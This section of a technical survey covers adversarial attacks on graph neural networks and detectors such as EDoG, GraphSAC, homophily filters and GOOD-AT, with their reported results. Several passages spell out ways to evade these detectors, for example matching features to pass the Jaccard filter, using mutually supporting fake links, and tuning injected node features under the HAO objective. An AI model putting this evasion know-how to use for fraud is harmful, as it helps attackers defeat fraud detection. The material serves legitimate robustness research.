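Adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows the defence, the model's weights and the whole graph. Researchers in image classification began to insist on this assumption after *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) circumvented seven of nine recently accepted defences. Research on network intrusion detection, where machine-learning models look for malicious traffic, suggests that the assumption often does not describe real attackers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes a conclusion that Apruzzese and colleagues reached with partners in industry: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the practical attacks in that field are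 simple changes made without knowing the model or being able to query it.

Another limit is that few graph attackers can rewrite arbitrary edges. A fraudster can usually create links from accounts he controls, but not between two strangers. Bahi therefore considers robustness a central concern in fields with active adversaries and a more theoretical one elsewhere.

This counterpoint is stronger for SVD-GCN than for the Jaccard filter. The attack on SVD-GCN uses the eigenvectors of the whole clean graph and works best by linking nodes of very high degree, so an outsider with a handful of accounts would struggle to carry it out. An attacker can get past the Jaccard filter without gradients or access to the model, either by choosing accounts that share features with the target or by giving their own accounts a few matching features. Someone whose first fake links had failed might well try this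 without knowing that a filter was there.

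## EDoG: finding adversarial edges with a model of how the graph would grow

*EDoG* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns from the graph itself which links it would ordinarily contain and flags edges that fit badly, whereas the Jaccard filter checks each edge against one fixed property. It takes a graph that someone may have altered and gives every edge a suspicion score. It works without a clean copy of the graph or information about which attack to expect, and unlike GOOD-AT, a detector described later, it needs no simulated attacks.

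EDoG scores only the edges that are present, so it cannot flag links that an attacker has deleted. With a 5% budget on Cora, Metattack adds 226 edges and deletes 27, so a perfect version of EDoG would miss only about a tenth of the changes. EDoG ranks the edges from most to least suspect, and the defender has to decide how many of the top-ranked edges to delete.

### Link prediction as a detector

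Link prediction means estimating which pairs of nodes are likely to be linked, such as which members of a social network know each other. It is hard because so few pairs are linked. On Cora, a predictor that wrongly accepts only 1% of the unlinked pairs produces nearly seven false links for every real one. In *The Case For Anomalous Link Discovery* (2005), Rattigan and Jensen demonstrated the effect of this imbalance and proposed using the same models to find the least likely links among those that already exist. Even simple models that did badly at predicting links could do quite well at this.

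*When Recommendation Goes Wrong* (2016) describes a working system of this type at Google. The system checks suggested pairs of related places and removes those that fit badly with the surrounding links or make little sense given what the two places are. Xu, Wang and colleagues drew on this method for EDoG's link-prediction features and also used it as a baseline.

The Katz index, another of their baselines, shows how a link predictor can expose an adversarial edge without any training. It counts the routes between two nodes $u$ and $v$ and gives longer routes less weight:

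$$K_{uv} = \sum_{l \ge 1} \beta^{l}\,(A^{l})_{uv}.$$

The entry $(A^l)_{uv}$ is the number of routes of length $l$ between $u$ and $v$, and $\beta$ is a small positive number. To test an existing edge, one can remove it and compute the index for its endpoints. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$. If two linked papers share two neighbours, the two routes of length 2 between them contribute $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$. If an attacker has linked a machine-learning paper to a biology paper, and the shortest remaining route between them has six steps, that route contributes about $0.00000002$. The fake edge therefore looks far less likely than the genuine one.

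Attacks tend to leave this kind of trace. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same node are linked to each other. On Cora, Metattack with a 5% budget lowers it from 0.238 to 0.223, which suggests that the added edges rarely join nodes that already have neighbours in common.

Genuine edges can look just as suspicious, though. If a paper has only one link, removing it leaves no path between the two papers it joined, so the link's Katz index is exactly zero. A predictor that uses only links will therefore give its lowest scores to the links of poorly connected nodes. These nodes are also the easiest to attack, and they lose the most when a defender deletes a genuine link by mistake. Node features can help, because a paper's words may show that its only citation makes sense.

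### A generative model trained on small pieces of the graph

A learned detector has to train on the graph it is inspecting, and that graph may contain adversarial edges. If the model learns that such edges are normal, it won't flag them. Xu, Wang and colleagues handle this by sampling many small two-hop subgraphs, each consisting of a node, its neighbours, their neighbours and the links among them. If only a few edges are adversarial, most of these subgraphs contain none.

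The argument uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose the graph has $M$ edges, $k$ of them adversarial, and a sampled subgraph $S$ contains $m$ edges. If every edge is equally likely to appear in the sample, then

$$\Pr[S \text{ contains an adversarial edge}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr[e_i \in S] \;=\; \frac{k\,m}{M}.$$

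For a subgraph with 40 of Cora's edges, the bound is about 0.7% with one adversarial edge and 3.7% with five. Real two-hop subgraphs are not uniform samples of edges, but this can help the defender when an attack targets one node, because the adversarial edges all touch that node and tend to appear together in the few subgraphs near it.

The argument fails for large global attacks. If an attacker adds 271 edges to Cora, 5% of the total, a 40-edge subgraph contains almost two of them on average, and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. Under uniform sampling, only about one subgraph in seven would be clean. EDoG therefore also removes suspicious-looking edges from the graph before training. This gives the model cleaner examples but also removes some unusual genuine links, so the model may score such links as less normal than they are.

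The generative model learns to build the subgraphs by adding one edge at a time. In general, a model of this type gives a subgraph with edges $e_1, \dots, e_m$ the probability

$$p(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(e_t \mid S_{t-1}),$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the partial graph just before the model adds edge $e_t$. Each factor measures how natural it would have been for the graph to grow in that way, and a low factor makes the edge suspect. Suppose that 20 pairs of nodes are still unlinked at some step. A model that knew nothing would give each of them a probability of 0.05. A trained model might give 0.2 to a link between two papers with common neighbours and 0.004 to a link between the target and an unrelated paper. Taking $-\ln p$ as the suspicion score gives about 1.6 for the plausible link and 5.5 for the fake one.

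An ordinary link predictor scores an edge using the whole finished graph, including anything else the attacker has added. A model that builds the graph step by step scores each edge using only the edges that came before it. Other fake edges therefore can't raise the score of the first one, although earlier fake edges might still raise the scores of later ones.

### Why several bad edges on one node are harder to catch

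This support between adversarial edges is the main weakness of link prediction as a detector. Suppose an attacker links the target to five biology papers that all cite one another. When the detector removes one of these links to check it, four two-step routes remain, because the target still links to the other four papers and each of them links to the fifth. With $\beta = 0.05$, these routes contribute $4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.01$ to the Katz index, twice the contribution from the two shared neighbours of the genuine edge above. Each fake link raises the scores of the others, so the detector may well rate them as more normal than the target's genuine links.

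For these cases EDoG looks at nodes. In a graph with homophily, a node whose neighbours are split between classes is unusual. EDoG describes each node's neighbourhood by its mix of classes, using features such as how many classes occur and how often the commonest one does. It then gives these features to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns the region where most of the data lie and needs no examples of anomalies. The SVM scores a new point $x$ by

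$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho.$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity between $x$ and a training point $x_i$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\rho$, and a negative value marks $x$ as an outlier. A target with three genuine neighbours from class A and five fake ones from class B has an unusual mix, no matter how well its fake links support one another.

The class mix is only informative when a node has enough neighbours. A node with two links, each to a different class, may not have been attacked. Link prediction and the generative model work best on an isolated bad edge and worst on a node that has received many. EDoG therefore combines the scores according to the degrees of an edge's endpoints, relying on the outlier score for well-connected nodes and on the other scores for nodes with few links.

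An attacker can still overwhelm the outlier score. If the target has one genuine neighbour in class A and the attacker adds five from class B, the neighbourhood looks much like that of an ordinary class B paper with one stray citation. The target's own text still belongs to class A, which would reveal the attack, but the class mix of its neighbours doesn't capture that. The features also need class labels, and a defender would have to fill in most of them with the classifier's predictions, some of which the attack may have corrupted.

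### What the tests found

Xu, Wang and colleagues tested EDoG on Cora, Citeseer, a private graph of transaction rules from a large company, and two types of synthetic graph. They used four types of attack, including Metattack and an attack that changes a single edge. When EDoG was given no information about the attack type, its average AUC over the three real graphs was about 0.86 for the single-edge attack and about 0.76, 0.83 and 0.73 for the other three.

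The abstract of *EDoG* reports an AUC above 0.8 against four unseen attacks, but two of the four averages are lower, and the mean of all four is just under 0.80. Results on the company's graph, which outsiders cannot check, also raise the averages. On the public Citeseer graph, EDoG's AUC against Metattack was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 that random scores would give.

EDoG does better when the defender knows which type of attack to expect, with an AUC of around 0.85. One of the paper's comparisons lists this variant's scores as just "EDoG", which makes the system look stronger than it would be for a defender who doesn't know the attack type.

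The Katz index, a one-line formula that needs no training, detected the single-edge attack with an AUC of 0.85, only 0.01 below EDoG's pipeline with a generative model. This fits Rattigan and Jensen's finding that simple models do well on anomalous links. EDoG's added complexity has to be justified by its results on attacks that change several edges, where its scores are lower.

### What an AUC of 0.86 means when one edge in 5,000 is bad

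An AUC of 0.86 sounds good, but it leaves each clean edge a 14% chance of looking more suspect than the adversarial one, and a real graph has thousands of clean edges. If an attacker has added one edge to Cora's 5,429, the expected number of clean edges that rank above it is

$$(1 - 0.86) \times 5{,}429 \approx 760.$$

Someone checking the edges by hand, starting with the most suspicious, would look at an average of about 760 genuine links before reaching the fake one.

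The AUC alone does not determine how many clean edges a given threshold deletes along with the adversarial ones, because that depends on the full distribution of scores. As a rough guide, suppose that the scores of clean and adversarial edges follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.86 then puts the means about 1.53 standard deviations apart, which gives the following trade-off on Cora.

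| Share of clean edges deleted | Clean edges deleted | Chance of deleting the adversarial edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 21% |
| 5% | 271 | 45% |
| 10% | 543 | 60% |
| 25% | 1,357 | 80% |
| 40% | 2,172 | 90% |

Catching the adversarial edge 90% of the time would mean deleting two-fifths of the graph's edges. Even a threshold that misses it more than half the time deletes 271 genuine edges to remove at most one adversarial edge. As the Katz example shows, the deleted edges are unlikely to be random, because this type of detector disproportionately removes edges from nodes that have few.

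A larger attack improves the ratio, but the defender still deletes far more genuine edges than adversarial ones. Suppose an attacker adds 271 edges to Cora and the AUC is 0.73, the lowest of EDoG's four averages. On the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that catches half of the adversarial edges deletes about 136 of them and roughly 1,050 genuine ones, or almost eight genuine edges for each adversarial one. Adversarial edges make up 11% of the deleted set, compared with about 5% of the graph. The other 135 adversarial edges stay in the graph.

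The same detector looks much more useful for investigating a suspicious prediction than for automatically filtering the whole graph. If a bank wants to know why its model suddenly approved one customer, it needs to rank only that customer's links. With three genuine links and one fake, the bell-curve model ranks the fake link first about 71% of the time. This assumes that the genuine links get typical scores, which is optimistic for a poorly connected customer.

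### The adaptive test

The abstract also describes EDoG as difficult to bypass for an attacker who knows the full pipeline. To test this, Xu, Wang and colleagues used EDoG to score the pairs of nodes in the clean graph, then let the attacker use only the quarter that looked least suspicious. On Cora, the success rate of the single-edge attack fell from 0.475 to 0.070.

This drop is good evidence that EDoG's scores are related to how much damage an edge can do. A quarter of Cora's node pairs is still more than 900,000, which leaves each target about 680 possible partners on average. If ten partners could flip a target's prediction, a random quarter of all pairs would include at least one of them 94% of the time, so a random restriction of the same size would probably have hurt the attacker much less. Most of the damaging pairs must therefore be in the three-quarters that EDoG scores as more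 suspicious.

This result is weaker evidence that EDoG would stop an attacker in practice, partly because the test forbids far more edges than a usable threshold would. In the table above, a threshold that deletes 5% of the clean edges misses 55% of the adversarial edges, even though the attacker made no attempt to hide them. If an edge's chance of escaping detection were unrelated to its chance of flipping the target, about $0.475 \times 0.55 \approx 26\%$ of single-edge attacks would succeed and survive the filter. This estimate is crude because it combines an AUC averaged over three graphs with a success rate from one, but it is well above 7%. Xu, Wang and colleagues also gave no AUC for the edges that the restricted attacker chose, so there is no direct measure of how well EDoG detects them.

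The attacker in this test also works from a fixed list of least suspect pairs, which EDoG scores once, on the clean graph. The defender will compute scores on the attacked graph, where every added edge changes the scores of the others. An attacker with several edges could exploit this by linking the target to an unrelated paper, then linking that paper to one of the target's existing neighbours. The first link looks suspicious alone, but the second makes it less so by creating a two-step route between the target and the unrelated paper. Neither link needs to be on the list. The target with five mutually supporting links to biology papers is a more extreme case of the same trick.

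Experiments on a related kind of detector suggest that the difference can be large. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) attacked a tool that finds the edges most responsible for a prediction. Avoiding the nodes the tool had flagged beforehand hardly reduced detection, but optimising against its scores as they changed clearly reduced detection without making the attack less successful.

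Other researchers have attacked methods similar to EDoG's components. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018) makes small changes to a graph's links so that a neural link predictor gives the wrong prediction for a chosen pair of nodes. *BinarizedAttack* (2021) targets OddBall, a detector that computes anomaly scores for nodes from features of their neighbourhoods. The attacker lowers these scores by changing links, which changes the features. EDoG's one-class SVM also uses neighbourhood features.

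Attacking the whole of EDoG would be harder than attacking these parts. The defender trains the generative model on the attacked graph, so the attacker's edges affect the model as well as its input, and tracking that effect exactly would require differentiating through the training. Random sampling of subgraphs adds noise, and the filter and the degree rule may make the score jump. Mujkanovic and colleagues' method for attacking a known defence handles such obstacles with smooth substitutes. The Katz index would be a natural first substitute for EDoG because it is smooth, needs no training and does almost as well on single edges. However, detectors with similar AUCs can disagree about individual edges, so an attack on the Katz index might not work on EDoG.

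An attacker who optimises against the changing score would almost certainly do better than the one in EDoG's own test, because he could always fall back on the fixed list. How much better is unknown, because EDoG was not among the seven defences in the 2022 re-test and its own test covers only an attacker who avoids certain edges.

### Scoring edges by influence

More recent work scores edges by their effect on the classifier instead of their plausibility. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, 2026) starts from an upper bound on a GNN's test error. One term in the bound comes from the graph's Gram matrix, which records how similar the nodes are to one another in the network's representation. The method scores each edge by how much it changes this term and deletes the highest-scoring edges. It needs no training and works with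 any GNN, and Jia found that it consistently outperformed representative robust baselines and scaled to large graphs.

Influence is promising to measure because an attacker can more easily make a fake link look plausible than change the prediction with a link that has little influence. But the bound concerns error across the whole graph, and an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one node may need very little influence on that total. Jia's evidence that high-scoring edges are adversarial is also empirical. Adversarial edges are more common among them under the attacks tested, but a genuine edge that matters a lot to the classifier can score highly too.

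## Detecting suspect nodes and features, and attacks built to look normal

EDoG scores edges, but its class-mix test checks whether a node fits its surroundings, and several detectors use only this kind of check. The check suits attacks on a single target, where all the adversarial edges meet at one node. It also covers attackers who add new nodes and choose their features.

### Comparing a node's prediction with its neighbours'

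Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, looked for traces of Nettack in the output of the attacked GCN. For each node $i$ the GCN gives a probability distribution $p_i$ over the classes, and under homophily, linked nodes mostly get similar distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c \ln (p_c/q_c)$ measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. With $N(i)$ for the neighbours of node $i$, the two test statistics are

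$$\text{prox}_1(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j), \qquad \text{prox}_2(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|\,(|N(i)|-1)}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sum_{k\in N(i)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_k).$$

The first compares a node with its neighbours, and the second compares the neighbours with one another. Suppose a target has three neighbours to which the GCN gives a 90% chance of class A. Their predictions are identical, so $\text{prox}_2 = 0$. The attacker then links the target to three nodes with a 90% chance of class B. Each mixed pair has a divergence of about 1.76, and 18 of the 30 ordered pairs are mixed, so $\text{prox}_2$ rises to about 1.05.

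Zhang and colleagues set each threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the logarithm of the statistic on untouched training nodes, then taking the value that only a chosen share of clean nodes should exceed. The test flags a node if either statistic is above its threshold. It requires no simulated attacks and no training beyond that of the GCN.

The experiments used Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of political blogs, with 40 targets per graph. Nettack changed only links and reduced the GCN's accuracy on the Cora targets from 87.0% to 16.0%. With a false-alarm rate below 15%, the test caught 79.5% of the attacked nodes on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs. The second statistic worked better than the first.

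On a graph the size of Cora, a 15% false-alarm rate means flagging about 400 clean nodes to catch 32 of the 40 targets. Wrongly flagging a node does less harm than wrongly removing an edge, because flagging a node deletes nothing. *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which identifies victims by the variance among their neighbours, gives this as a reason to detect victims instead of filtering edges. The defender could, for example, send flagged nodes to a person or classify them from their features alone.

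The test did much worse against Metattack, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.72 for the two statistics on Cora and 0.61 and 0.73 on Citeseer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Nettack is easy to catch because it preserves the degree distribution of the whole graph but doesn't limit how unusual a single neighbourhood can be. An attacker who knew the test could avoid it. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, so for a target with three links the attacker could delete all three and add two links to class B nodes. The two new neighbours would agree with each other, the GCN would probably put the target in class B as well, and both statistics would be close to zero. The second statistic also has nothing to compare when a node has only one neighbour, and nodes with few links are the easiest to attack.

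A follow-up paper, *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021), added a test for whether a given group of nodes has been corrupted. It is a kernel two-sample test, which uses a similarity function to judge whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Testing a group can detect a shift too weak to show in any one node. The paper also applied its method to a network of Bitcoin transactions.

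### GraphSAC: random samples and consensus

Zhang and colleagues' statistics use predictions that the attack has already affected. Ioannidis, Berberidis and Giannakis (2019), in *GraphSAC*, instead estimated what each node's class would be if the bad nodes had no influence. They borrowed the idea from a method in image analysis that fits a model to many small random samples and keeps the fits that most of the data support. GraphSAC works as follows:

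1. Draw a small random set of nodes and use only their labels.
2. Spread those labels along the links with personalised PageRank, a method based on random walks, to get a class distribution for every node.
3. Count the nodes whose most likely class matches their actual label. Keep the draw if more than half match, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat 50 times and average the distributions from the draws that were kept, which gives a matrix $\hat P$.
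5. Score each node $n$ with label $y_n$ by $\phi_n = -\ln \hat P_{n,y_n}$, so that a node whose label is unlikely given its surroundings scores highly.

If $K$ of the $N$ nodes are bad and each draw takes $S$ nodes, the chance that a draw contains no bad node is about $(1-S/N)^K$. If each draw takes 5% of the nodes, this chance is 60% with 10 bad nodes but under 2% with 80, in which case 50 draws would include about one clean set. In practice GraphSAC tolerates some contamination. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the contaminated draws that passed the check contained too few bad nodes to affect the AUC.

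In the adversarial test of GraphSAC, Nettack changed the links of ten target nodes in each graph. The table compares GraphSAC's AUC with those of three other anomaly detectors.

| Detector | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAC | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Amen (compares features within a neighbourhood) | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Radar (flags nodes that fit a model badly) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
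| Graph autoencoder (flags nodes it reconstructs badly) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

With so few targets, the small leads on Citeseer and Cora mean little, but those on Polblogs and Pubmed are substantial.

Ioannidis and colleagues suggested using GraphSAC to flag adversarial input before it reaches a GNN. This is harder than their test implies, because GraphSAC needs a label for every node to check the draws and compute the scores. At test time, the classifier is supposed to provide the labels of the test nodes, so the defender would have to fill them in with predictions that the attack may have corrupted, as with EDoG's class-mix test. A target with the predicted label B and a neighbourhood full of class B nodes would look normal. GraphSAC is better suited to auditing a graph whose labels are already known.

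### Why injected nodes stand out

Attackers often cannot change existing records. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes injection as the feasible attack for someone who can only create new entities, such as a fraudster opening new accounts. The attacker adds a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links, and chooses their features within the range already found in the graph.

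Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that, against a linear version of a GCN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack that modifies the existing graph, with an equal or smaller budget. If a modification attack links target $u$ to node $v$, an injection attacker can instead add a new node $w$, link it to both, and choose its features so that $u$'s prediction changes by the same amount. The attacker can then keep adjusting those features to do more damage.

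These adjustments give the attack away. Chen and colleagues showed that, in this setup, each step of the optimisation leaves the cosine similarity between $w$ and $u$ the same or lower. To measure the effect, they defined the homophily of a node as the similarity between its features and the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j\in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\,X_j,$$

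where $d_u$ is the degree of $u$. Modification attacks shifted the distribution of this quantity slightly. Injection attacks produced a separate cluster of values far outside the original range.

A defender can therefore delete edges between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold, much as Jaccard-GCN does. Chen and colleagues, who mainly used GNNGuard and two faster variants, call such methods homophily defenders. In theory, even a mild threshold makes injection attacks less harmful than modification attacks. The defence works best for nodes with many links, similar neighbours or a confident prediction, because the attacker needs more extreme features to flip their predictions.

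### The harmonious term

The attacker can remove this signal by including it in his objective. Chen and colleagues' harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) is

$$\min_{G'}\; \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(f_\theta(G')) - \lambda\, C(G, G'), \qquad C(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u.$$

$G$ is the original graph, $G'$ is the altered graph, and $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes. The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the classifier does worse, and $C$ is the average homophily of the injected nodes, which measures how closely they resemble their neighbours. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to raise $C$.

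The worked example from the background section shows why this is so easy for the attacker. The target has the value 0.2, and a filter deletes edges whose endpoints differ by more than 1. A single injected node linked only to the target needs a value below about −1.19 to flip the prediction, so the filter deletes its edge. With two injected nodes, each value only needs to be below about −0.59. If the attacker sets both to −0.6, they differ from the target by 0.8, so their edges pass the filter and the prediction flips.

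Chen and colleagues tested HAO on six graphs against 38 models, with and without defences. They attacked after training, on unseen test nodes. They computed every attack on an ordinary three-layer GCN, then applied it to the other models. On Cora they injected 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, equivalent to 23% of the graph's edges. The table gives GNNGuard's accuracy in per cent under four injection attacks, which differ in how they choose links and features.

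| Attack | Cora, plain | Cora, with HAO | Citeseer, plain | Citeseer, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6 | – | 74.8 | – |
| PGD | 83.1 | 44.0 | 74.7 | 33.8 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 39.9 | 74.7 | 36.5 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 26.5 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 21.7 |

Without the extra term, the attacks barely affected GNNGuard. With it, GNNGuard's accuracy fell well below that of an MLP, which reached 61.8% on Cora and 65.6% on Citeseer. On OGB-arXiv, the accuracy of the best homophily defender fell from 64.5% to 49.4% under TDGIA, below the MLP's 52.5%.

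HAO makes an attack slightly weaker against models that do not filter by similarity. Averaged over all the models on Cora, adding HAO to TDGIA lowered accuracy only from 66.9% to 65.2%. Some models that combined several protections, such as adversarial training, normalisation between layers and similarity pruning, kept much higher accuracy, and for every attack on Cora at least one of them stayed above 75%. These models need special training, so they are not purely reactive defences.

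The attacker in this experiment knew only that defenders might use similarity, so an attack computed directly against GNNGuard could do more damage still.

### Blending in with the whole graph

An injected node can resemble its neighbours and still look odd compared with the rest of the graph. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran five standard anomaly detectors on a graph of products that people buy together. The detectors caught 98% of the nodes injected by the G-NIA attack, and 91% even when the attack used HAO. Deleting the flagged nodes reduced the misclassification rate under plain G-NIA from about 99% to 20%.

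Tao and colleagues then built an attack to get past these detectors. Their method, CANA, trains a second network to tell injected nodes from normal ones, using each node's features and its surroundings up to two links away. The attacker trains against this network until the injected nodes are hard to distinguish from normal ones. Tao and colleagues found that CANA evades the detectors while keeping a high success rate.

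Later attacks are also built to look normal. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) starts from the victim's features and changes them only within a fixed limit, which largely preserves homophily. It needs no surrogate model. *JANUS* (2025) aims to match both the features of individual nodes and the structure of the whole graph, and reports greater stealth and damage than earlier methods.

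On the defenders' side, Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, detect injected accounts without any labelled examples of fraud. For each node they average the neighbours' features, reversing the sign of any feature on which linked nodes tend to be opposites. They train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that gives a low "free energy" $F$ to inputs like those it was trained on, using accounts that nobody has reported for abuse. A node with features $v$ and neighbourhood average $c$ gets the score

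$$\text{CB}(v,c) = F(v,0) - F(v,c),$$

which measures how much more normal the node looks once the model takes its neighbours into account. The detector flags nodes with low scores, with a threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate ones.

In Bayram and Cordy's tests on an Ethereum graph with about 153,000 nodes and a Reddit graph with about 11,000, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.96 for four types of injected node. When they simulated gradual changes in normal behaviour without updating the detector, its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, while the rate for a version without neighbourhood information rose to between 89% and 100%.

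The four simulated attackers were fairly weak. Two had random noise in place of a real neighbourhood. The other two had features typical of fraud and tried to compensate by linking to 50 decoys or to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts. None chose features to match its neighbours, as HAO does. An attacker could do this by choosing his neighbours and copying their average features, even if, as Bayram and Cordy argue, he cannot control those features. This may be difficult for a real fraudster, whose features partly record the fraud, such as a burst of incoming payments. The 0.96 figure also excludes attackers with access to the detector's gradients, which Bayram and Cordy treat as a separate stress test.

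### Altered features on existing nodes

Evidence about features comes mainly from injection attacks, which involve the features of new nodes. There is very little evidence on reactive defences against an attacker who edits the features of existing nodes. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* describes far less work on feature attacks than on structural ones and calls this a significant gap, because feature attacks can be very effective. Zhang and colleagues assumed unchanged features in their 2019 test, and the Nettack experiment with GraphSAC altered only links. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025), a purifier described later, also assumes that the attacker leaves features unchanged.

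The assumption matters most for defences that compare features, since a few matching features can get a fake link past the Jaccard filter.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studies models trained to work on many different graphs by converting their features into a common form. Four attempts to correct attacked inputs all failed against an attacker who knew the defence. A detector fitted only to clean data worked better, and it also flagged an attack on the distribution of features. On the model GFT, the detector's AUC stayed near 0.87 even when the attacker tried to remain close to clean data. On GraphAny, the attacker could push detection towards chance, but the attack's success rate then fell from 0.37 to 0.12. On ZeroG, the AUC was only 0.66. *TopFeaRe*, a recent defence, treats changes to links and features together.

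### When the old answer is no longer right

The experiments so far count a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the node's original label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) questions whether that label still applies after the graph is changed. People can see that a slightly altered photograph still shows a cat, but they can't easily tell whether a paper with five new citations still looks like a machine-learning paper. LRBCD caps the changes per node because of the same concern.

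To find out how often the right answer changes, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a known probability distribution. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% otherwise, which roughly matches Cora. Features come from two bell curves whose centres are $K$ standard deviations apart, so a larger $K$ makes features more informative. Because the distribution is known, they could calculate the most probable class of any node exactly. They used this optimal classifier, called the Bayes classifier, as the reference for the right answer.

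In these graphs, each neighbour from class A multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by about $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. At $K=1$, the features of a typical class A node multiply these odds by about 1.6. A node with three class A neighbours therefore has odds of about 120 to 1 in favour of A. If an attacker adds four class B neighbours, the odds fall to about 0.4 to 1, so B is now more likely, and a classifier that still predicts A is not accounting for the evidence in the graph.

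Gosch and colleagues added links from test nodes to nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which this changed the reference classifier's prediction.

| Links added | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| The node's degree | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 |

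Classifying by features alone can reach 68% accuracy at $K=1$, 83% at $K=2$ and 93% at $K=3$, so the problem is worst where the classifier most needs the links. The last row uses Nettack's usual budget.

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust when it keeps its old answer after the right one has changed. With a budget equal to the node's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along links, reduced this to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. On Cora-ML, where there is no way to check whether the right answer has changed, the GCN's prediction for a typical node with one link stayed the same after more than ten links were added to similar nodes of another class. They conjecture that the most resistant predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust too.

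Ordinary robustness tests still have some use, because the same budgets also allow many changes that fool the GNN but not the referee. Gosch and colleagues found that correcting for changed labels did not alter the ranking of models under strong attacks, though it could change the ranking considerably under weak ones.

The referee also treats every link as genuine evidence. Fake citations do not change what a paper is about, so a purifier is right to remove them and restore the old label. But if a criminal takes over an honest customer's account and starts dealing with other criminals, the new links are real and the old label is wrong. Both cases can produce the same altered graph, and a purifier given only that graph must treat them the same way. Standard benchmarks cannot detect when restoring the old label is wrong, because they score every altered node against its original label.

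## GOOD-AT: a detector trained on simulated attacks

A defender can attack their own graph and use the simulated attacks as training data. Adversarial training does this to make the classifier harder to mislead, whereas GOOD-AT, the method Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) present in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, does it to train a detector. GOOD-AT leaves the classifier trained on the clean graph unchanged and deletes suspect edges before each prediction.

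### The case against hardening the classifier

Adversarial training gives the classifier an altered graph and penalises any answer other than the node's original label. Li and colleagues object that the original label may no longer be right. For images, they show that adversarial training amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

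where $p$ gives the true class probabilities, $p_\theta$ gives the model's, and $x'$ ranges over slightly altered versions of the image $x$. The ideal model gives the same answer for $x$ and everything near it. That is correct as long as the alterations never change what the picture shows.

A node's class depends on its features $x$ and its local links $S$, which the attack replaces with $\hat S$. The divergence becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y\mid x,S)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x,\hat S))$. If $\hat S$ indicates a different class from $S$, adversarial training pushes the model towards a wrong answer, because it still uses the original class as the target. The model might then predict that class for an unattacked node with the same neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues found that in synthetic graphs a few added links are often enough to change the class the links indicate. Li and colleagues think nodes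 with few links are most at risk, because attacks favour them and a global budget does not cap the changes per node.

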